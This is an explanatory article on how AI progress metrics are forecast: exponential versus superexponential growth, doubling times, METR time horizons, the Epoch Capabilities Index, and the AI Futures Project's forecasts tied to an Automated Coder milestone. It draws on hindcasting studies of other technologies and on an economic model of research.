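# Steady exponential growth as the default forecast for AI metrics, and when growth turns superexponential near automated coding

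## What do exponential and superexponential growth mean for an AI metric?

People often forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by measuring how fast a quantity has grown over several years and extrapolating that growth. The quantity might be the computing power used to train a model or the length of the programming tasks a model can finish. Many of these quantities have grown by a roughly constant factor each year, which makes their growth exponential. Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential, especially once AI systems do most of the programming at the companies that build them. Two forecasts that start from the same present values can therefore give dates years apart for the same milestone, because they use different growth curves.

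### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/T), and its yearly growth factor is 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3x a year, and one of 4 months means 8x. Tenfold growth each year means a doubling every 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a move from 7 months to 3.5 raises growth from 3.3x a year to nearly 11x.

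Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth forms a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the line curves upward. In subexponential growth, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the line gradually flattens. S-shaped growth, usually modeled with a logistic curve, looks nearly exponential early on, then slows and levels off below a ceiling.

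AI metrics often follow S-shaped curves because most tests have a maximum score. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumed such a curve when projecting scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecast is part of the background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling lies. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist, fitted a logistic curve to the same scores without setting a ceiling in advance, and the fit implied that scores were already almost at their maximum. The physicist did not believe that result, which Lifland and Jurkovic had avoided only by choosing the ceiling themselves.

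### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 7 months. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled at about that rate from 2019 to 2025, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). The quantity passes 1,000 after 70 months and a million after 140. It keeps growing forever but is finite at every date.

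If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the next three take 6.3, about 5.7 and about 5.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, which is just under six years.

| Months elapsed | Every doubling takes 7 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
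| 24 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| 36 | 35 | 116 |
| 48 | 116 | about 2,000 |
| 60 | 380 | about 360,000 |
| 70 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The 10% rule comes from Lifland and Jurkovic, who made each doubling take 10% less time in their superexponential case and 10% more in their subexponential one. They published no equation, but *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* derives it. With a first doubling time T₀ and a reduction α, the curve reaches infinity at T₀/α, even if it starts a billion times lower. That is odd for a forecast, though according to the critique someone could still defend the curve as an approximation over a limited range. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must become unreliable at some point before T₀/α.

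"Superexponential" also describes many curves that never reach infinity at any date. The same essay fits two superexponential curves to the data on task length. One follows the shrinking-doublings rule, with each doubling about 8% shorter than the last. The other puts the square of time in the exponent, so it keeps steepening without ever reaching infinity. The two are nearly identical over the observed years, but by 2030 the first has reached infinity and the second has reached tasks of a few months. Calling a trend superexponential without specifying the curve therefore leaves most of the forecast open.

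### A single step up, or a curve that keeps bending

A growth rate can also rise once and then stay constant, which is called a trend break. If a doubling time drops from 7 months to 4, yearly growth rises from 3.3x to 8x, and a logarithmic chart shows two straight lines that meet at a kink. Growth after the kink is faster but still exponential, and one kink is no reason to expect another. If growth keeps accelerating, the line on the chart keeps getting steeper. A forecaster can therefore use a steeper straight line after a trend break, but needs a curve for continuing acceleration.

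Forecasters have already disagreed about whether growth in task length is superexponential. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that the doubling time was about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against 7 months for the whole period from 2019. They counted this as evidence of superexponential growth but warned that it rested on few data points. A physicist replied that developers might simply have moved onto a faster exponential or enjoyed a temporary burst. Daniel Kokotajlo's view, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), was closer to the burst explanation. He argued that companies had begun in 2024 to scale up reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and could not keep scaling it at that pace once it made up most of their training. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate, though he thought it plausible but unlikely that superexponential growth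 had already begun.

A handful of measurements cannot settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Two points give a growth rate, and a third can show that the rate has changed, but it takes more to tell a one-off change from a continuing one. Each step also compares differences between uncertain numbers. METR (2026), the research organisation that measures task length, put the usual error at about a factor of 2, or one doubling, in each direction, and worse for the newest models. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, because their errors tend to be correlated. In the worked example above, the steady and accelerating curves stay within a factor of 2 of each other for about two and a half years, by which time the accelerating quantity has grown almost fortyfold.

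More careful statistics do not solve this problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results task by task. Four different curve shapes, including a plain exponential and one that levels off, fit the data equally well but gave different forecasts.

### What the metrics measure

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. Software efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of training compute, relative to a reference date. Effective compute is the product of the two. If a better method reaches last year's level of ability with half the calculation, software efficiency has doubled, and so has the effective compute of a developer whose budget hasn't changed. Yearly growth factors also multiply. For example, if training compute grew 4x in a year and software efficiency grew 3x, effective compute would grow 12x.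 On a logarithmic chart, multiplication becomes addition, so two straight trends produce a straight trend, and a bend in one bends the total unless the other cancels it.

Software efficiency is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of around 10x growth a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. Any single number is a simplification, because the gain from an improvement can depend on how much compute a developer uses. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger.

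Other metrics measure what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI. Time horizon, the task length discussed above, is measured by how long a skilled human takes. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

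Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming work at an AI company, where 1 means no speedup and 2 means twice the speed. Revenue, measured here as the annualised sales of the leading AI developer, is a cruder guide to AI ability because it also depends on prices and the share of computers set aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project.

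### The shape depends on the unit

Whether growth counts as exponential depends partly on the metric's scale, and ECI is the clearest example. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The group put the frontier at 161 points in August 2026 and its growth at 15 points a year. That growth is a straight line on an ordinary chart, and it corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Percentage changes in ECI aren't meaningful because the scale's zero is a convention. Someone who calculated them would find a rise of 9.3% in one year and 8.5% in the next, and might wrongly report a slowdown.

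The AI Futures Project found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. As long as that relation holds, revenue grows exponentially when ECI rises linearly, and if ECI's rise accelerated, both revenue and effective compute would grow superexponentially.

Coding uplift is trickier because it starts from 1. The group therefore works with uplift minus 1, the part that AI contributes, which grows exponentially in the group's simplest model. If uplift is 2 and AI's part doubles every 5 months, uplift takes about 7.9 months to go from 2 to 4, 6.1 months from 4 to 8 and 5.5 months from 8 to 16. Uplift's growth is technically superexponential, but its doublings get quicker only because the initial 1 becomes a smaller share of the total. A forecaster who reports an acceleration in uplift should say whether uplift itself or uplift minus 1 has accelerated.

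Whether growth is superexponential also depends on the horizontal axis. Time horizon might double with every fixed multiple of effective compute and still grow superexponentially over calendar time, because the growth of effective compute was speeding up. It might also do so while effective compute grew at a steady rate, if time horizon became easier to extend as it got longer. The chart over calendar time could look the same in both cases. According to the AI Futures Project, people disagree strongly about how superexponential time horizon is in effective compute, and this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

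### The Automated Coder and the claim of August 2026

The AI Futures Project ties the upward turn in its forecasts to a milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI capable enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Under the stricter wording in the group's December 2025 description of its model, the AI must be able to do the company's coding with no human coders and 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as human coders would without AI. The definition covers only coding and excludes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The milestone is also less demanding than the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, which had to work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, with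 30 times as many copies running as the company had engineers.

In their update of 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in coding uplift by assuming that its doubling time stays constant. They wrote in a footnote that "Steady exponential growth is a reasonable default assumption for many metrics in AI" and that the assumption roughly matched their own past estimates. They added that in their fuller modelling, progress looks exponential for some time until "the trend goes superexponential as we approach AC" (the Automated Coder).

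These two claims need different evidence. The default is what to assume without a better model. It applies to "many" metrics rather than all of them, it comes with no stated cause, and past data can support or undermine it. The upward turn comes from the AI Futures Model, where it happens mainly because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The footnote doesn't give a date for the turn or a measure of how sharp it will be.

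Someone can accept steady exponential growth as the default forecast and still doubt that growth turns superexponential near automated coding. But the turn is hard to refute with past data, because the model also produces a nearly straight line while the Automated Coder is still far off. In August, the forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

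By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought the speed-up in AI progress had come earlier than they expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred from a METR estimate that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

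## Why is a constant growth rate a sensible first assumption?

Forecasters who think AI progress has already sped up still need a baseline for measuring the speed-up, and most of them use a constant growth rate. The case for this assumption draws on general reasoning about what to assume when nobody fully understands a trend, the record of other technologies, and a simple model of research. All of these arguments are stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades.

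### Guessing in ignorance

A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate only has to estimate that rate. Anyone who predicts a change in the rate also has to estimate its timing, direction and size. Without evidence on those points, it is hard to do better than a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which at least lies between the forecasts of people who expect acceleration and those who expect a slowdown.

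Exponential growth must eventually flatten, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a reply to the common objection that all exponentials become S-curves. His example of growth that ended is the airspeed record. Each type of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it, and the record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. Alexander also lists forecasters who predicted a change in trend too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy analysts predicted year after year that solar installation would plateau, while it kept growing. A Wharton team made a similar prediction about METR's time horizons in early 2026, and by Alexander's account the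 next model to come out proved them wrong.

For a trend that is a complete mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. This assumes that the observer has arrived at a random point in the trend's life. If the trend has run for t years, it will end within s more years only if the observer arrived in the last s/(t + s) of its life, so that fraction is the probability that it ends by then. Alexander gives the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour, with a probability of 60/(10 + 60), or 86%.

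Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%, and the median forecast is for it to last another seven years. He says he isn't sure what the probability distribution behind this calculation means for AI.

The same formula gives a 59% chance that the trend changes within ten years and an 81% chance that it changes within thirty, so Lindy's law is a reason not to extrapolate for thirty years. Another reason is that thirty years of growth at 5x a year, the recent rate for training compute, would multiply compute by about 10²¹. Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when the trend ends.

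The result also depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted, which for Alexander is the last time the trend changed shape. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the best ECI scores rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. That faster trend is only about two years old, so by Lindy's law it would have roughly an even chance of changing again within two years.

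Alexander treats the law as a fallback for people who have no model of what drives the trend. He thinks someone who predicts a ceiling should either say what will cause it or accept the default. The same goes for someone who predicts acceleration.

Simplicity alone doesn't justify assuming constant percentage growth, though. Adding the same amount every year is just as simple as multiplying by the same factor, and it gives very different forecasts. The reason to prefer multiplying has to come from experience.

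### How constant rates have forecast other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other formulas used annual production or combined several of these variables.

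Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Adding terms tended to make forecasts less accurate. One formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. These results are modest evidence for preferring a simple rule.

The researchers found that errors grew with the length of the forecast, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they projected that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of 2 either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of 5. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the formulas used to forecast them.

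Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases Nagy and colleagues studied. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, and cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, then cost falls at the constant rate wg, as Moore's law predicts. Their data therefore can't show whether technologies improve simply as time passes or because people keep making more of them. If the production of solar panels suddenly began to grow faster, for example, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave an error of similar size in the same direction.

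Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should be expected to miss. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. The forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years beyond the latest value. The expected squared error is then proportional to

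τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks accumulating, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The second comes from misjudging the rate, and it exceeds the first once τ is greater than m. If a forecaster has seven years of AI data, most of the error in forecasts up to seven years ahead therefore comes from random shocks, and most of the error in longer forecasts comes from misjudging the growth rate. Lindy's law gives a similar horizon through different reasoning.

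Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 hindcasts, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, which roughly doubled the mean squared error. Some technologies had clear trend breaks, but these weren't large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, at least up to windows of 16 years. Tests with windows of up to 35 years gave similar results, but fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for windows beyond 16 years. If growth rates had been drifting a lot, the older data should have made the forecasts worse, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that the rates were close to constant.

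The method still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond's central forecast was that this would continue, but they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. More than about 11 years ahead, progress across the whole sample was also slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this well.

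One reason to discount these results when applying them to AI is that Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using the full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, among them nuclear electricity. Their success rate therefore describes technologies that turned out to keep improving, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones will.

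AI is also improving much faster than anything in the sample. The fastest case there, DNA sequencing, got cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The nearest equivalent for AI is the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, the most capable ones available. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tended to improve more erratically, so forecasts for AI may need wider error bars than forecasts for solar panels or plastics.

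### Over a century, the rate itself rose

Of the technologies in these records, computing is the most similar to AI, and its growth rate hasn't been constant over long periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, half of them adjusted for cost. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century, so they run from punched cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and integrated circuits. The paper includes only values that set a new record. In all six series the doubling times got shorter, and statistical tests rejected a constant growth rate.

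The researchers could not tell what kind of acceleration it was. A smooth curve that reaches infinity on a definite date fitted about as well as two straight segments, the second steeper than the first. The two-segment line scored better on five of the six measures, but the margins were too small to be strong evidence. The researchers also doubted that this line was useful for forecasting, because someone who allows for one new trend has no basis for ruling out another.

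The two sets of results are compatible if growth rates change slowly enough that a constant rate works for a decade or two but fails over a century. Farmer and Lafond suggested that Moore's law might be a reasonable approximation over spans of up to about 50 years. The known errors also go in both directions. Long-range forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's mixed sample were slightly too optimistic, while a constant rate would have badly underestimated progress in computing over a hundred years.

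However, how long a trend lasts may depend on how much the quantity has changed rather than how many years have passed. The cost of solar modules halved about five times in the 34 years that Farmer and Lafond's data cover. Frontier training compute has been doubling every 5.2 months, so five doublings take 26 months. If the amount of change is what matters, a method that works for 20 years with solar panels might work for only two or three with AI. None of these studies tested that possibility.

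### Steady growth when ideas get harder to find

The record shows that steady growth is common without explaining it. For AI software, the usual explanation comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Let S be software efficiency and R research effort. Then, leaving out constants,

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

The parameter β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which can be called G:

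G = R / S^β

If research effort stays the same while S rises, G falls. With β = 0.5, for example, every fourfold improvement in software halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce. But if research effort grows at a constant rate g, the added effort raises G while ideas becoming harder to find lowers it. G changes at a proportional rate of g − βG, so it rises when it is below g/β, falls when it is above, and eventually settles at g/β.

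If research effort grows at g = 0.5 a year and β = 0.5, software efficiency S grows at a steady rate of 0.5/0.5 = 1 a year. These are continuous rates, so effort multiplies by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each year, and S multiplies by e, or about 2.7. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and the difficulty term S^0.5 grows by 1.65x a year, but research effort grows just as fast, so the growth rate of S stays constant.

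The table shows how software efficiency's yearly growth factor would change from that steady state if research effort grew at a different rate.

| Years after the change | Effort still grows 1.65x a year | Effort growth drops to 1.28x a year | Effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 2.72 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
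| Long run | 2.72 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the company employs as many researchers and runs as many experiments as before, but its growth rate still halves within two years.

Researchers disagree about what to count as effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts only the compute that companies spend on experiments, because compute might be the main bottleneck. With that measure, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth of software efficiency. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, instead counts human researchers, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In the steady state, that implies a β below 1, as in the example.

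The example's 2.7x a year is close to the lower estimates of software progress. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives around 10x as his personal best guess, which would require research effort to grow by about 3.2x a year with the same β. The steady state also depends on g being constant. If AI systems supply a growing share of the research, effort rises along with software efficiency, and growth may not settle at a fixed rate.

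### What the inputs have been doing

In the Jones equation, steady growth in research effort leads to steady growth in software, so we need to check whether the inputs to AI have been growing steadily. Most public estimates of these inputs come from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5x | Since 2020 | None reported |
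| Cost of training them | 3.5x | Current estimate | None reported |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 | Down from about 6x in 2023 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | Since 2023 | Nearly flat to mid-2024, then roughly doubled |
| Software efficiency | 10x | Ho's best guess, February 2026 | Data too poor to tell |

Training compute is the best measured of these. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. The figures for cost and chips are roughly consistent with this. If spending grows 3.5x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computation each year, compute should grow 5.2x a year. But the 5x rate is an average over six years, and in February 2026 Ho remarked that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

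Chip sales show the clearest change in growth rate. They grew 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown far more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Performance per dollar also improves in spurts, as each new generation takes over. An input's growth can vary a lot from year to year and still look steady over five years.

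Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. If runs had stayed the same length, training compute would have grown about 3.6x a year. This is close to the growth in capacity of the largest single data centre. According to Epoch AI, that capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year.

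Developers have also been getting more out of the chips they use to run models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the computing power behind it had grown 2.6x.

Software efficiency is much harder to measure. The estimates Ho collected have central values between 3x and 20x a year, and some of their error ranges run from 2x to 200x. Researchers work from small sets of public models whose training compute is often unknown, and they have almost no data on post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. Multiplying Ho's 80% range of 2x to 50x by the 5x growth in training compute shows that effective compute could be growing between 10x and 250x a year.

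These estimates also cannot confirm that the growth is steady. In an earlier paper, Ho modelled software progress as an exponential function of time. Such a model can be used to estimate the average rate, but a constant rate is one of its assumptions.

Ho also found the high estimates hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10x a year it should be about a million times as efficient. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Another part may come from a few techniques that help more as models get bigger. If so, some of what researchers measure as software progress comes from growing compute and would fade if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept working just as hard.

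### Why revenue is a weaker guide

Revenue is easier to observe than software efficiency. It has grown very quickly, but at rates that vary considerably by company and period. Epoch AI reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023–2024. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier revenue was around $20 billion and growing 4.1x a year. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, at tenfold a year, but Lifland and colleagues expected that growth to slow soon. In August 2026, their median estimate of current growth was 5x to 7x a year.

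Small differences in the growth rate matter a lot in a long extrapolation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), revenue growing 4.1x a year would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. At Anthropic's former rate of 10x a year, it would reach that level more than two years earlier. The AI Futures Project gave this method some weight but noted that revenue trends "change all the time" and that earlier fast-growing technology sectors had all eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to a given level of AI ability.

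Falling prices further weaken the link between revenue and the pace of research. If the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as *The Price of Progress* found, a customer who kept buying the same amount of the same ability would soon bring in very little revenue. Revenue grows because customers use far more AI or move to better, more expensive models, and either can change while the pace of research stays the same. When companies use a larger share of their computing power to serve customers, they leave less for experiments, so revenue can rise while research effort falls.

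Revenue also matters because it helps pay for the inputs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

### The default needs inputs that keep growing

A developer can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Once the leading companies have most of the supply, their growth will depend on total chip production, and Epoch AI thinks they may be much closer to that point within a few years. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need savings or outside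 money to keep expanding.

Exponential growth in spending quickly becomes implausible. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5x a year, a run would cost about $150 billion in four years and $1.8 trillion in six. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project expects compute, labour and data to stop growing at their present rates at some point, perhaps soon.

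A constant growth rate is therefore a reasonable assumption as long as companies can keep multiplying their investment. Holding investment at today's record level would not sustain that rate.

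## Do measures of AI ability really grow at a steady rate?

Computing power and spending can grow steadily even if models' abilities don't. To track abilities, researchers need a measure that works for models from both 2019 and 2026. An ordinary benchmark can't do this, because the best models soon score close to its maximum. Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are the best-known attempts at such a measure, and both show growth speeding up in 2024.

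### From test results to a time horizon

METR's test suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. When it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

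METR next fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and H is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve amounts to

odds of success = (H/t)^k

where k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/k).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. That implies a k of about 1, so halving a task's length doubles the model's odds of success. On this curve, the model has a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, 67% for an eight-hour task and 33% for a 32-hour task.

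GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven-month doublings to four-month ones

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025 and is the source of the seven-month doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks of about two seconds. A later version of the paper estimated around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

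METR then applied the method to nine other benchmarks and found that horizons also grew exponentially, though their lengths differed widely between subject areas. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Exponential growth is therefore not limited to METR's own tasks, but a horizon measured on one kind of work applies only to that kind of work.

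METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times from the old and new suites. The new trend relies on the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
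|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

On both suites, growth looks faster when measured from a later starting date. METR's choice of tasks partly determines how clear the speed-up is. With the original suite, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period (162 to 223 days). With the new suite, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the original suite's interval for the whole period. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

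The suite can no longer measure the best models well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview about 16, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from an extended set of tests. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and some are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

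### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models' scores rather than from human working times. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that hugobowne describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is a logistic function of a(C − D), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together.

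Suppose model X scores 60% and model Y scores 90% on an easy benchmark, while Y scores 10% and model Z scores 50% on a hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, Y's ability is 1.8 units above X's, and Z's is 2.2 units above Y's. X and Z have no benchmark in common, but Y's scores on both benchmarks put all three models on the same scale. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale upwards in this way as long as some models have scores on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

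The best ECI scores rise along one nearly straight line until 2024 and along a steeper one afterwards. Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024 and estimated that growth became 90% faster, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. Its dashboard dates the break to September 2024, with growth rising from 6 points a year to 14. The exact date and size of the break are uncertain, but growth roughly doubled in both versions. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

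Growth hasn't slowed since. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian technology press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

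ECI and time horizon also give similar growth rates. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days, almost the same as METR's 131 days since 2023. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Forecasters can still use the rule to estimate horizons that METR's suite can't measure directly. Naam cites one such estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

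### Why growth sped up in 2024

The leading explanation for the acceleration is the one Kokotajlo gave, that companies scaled up reinforcement learning. Until 2024, companies spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The added reinforcement learning relied especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with this change and with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

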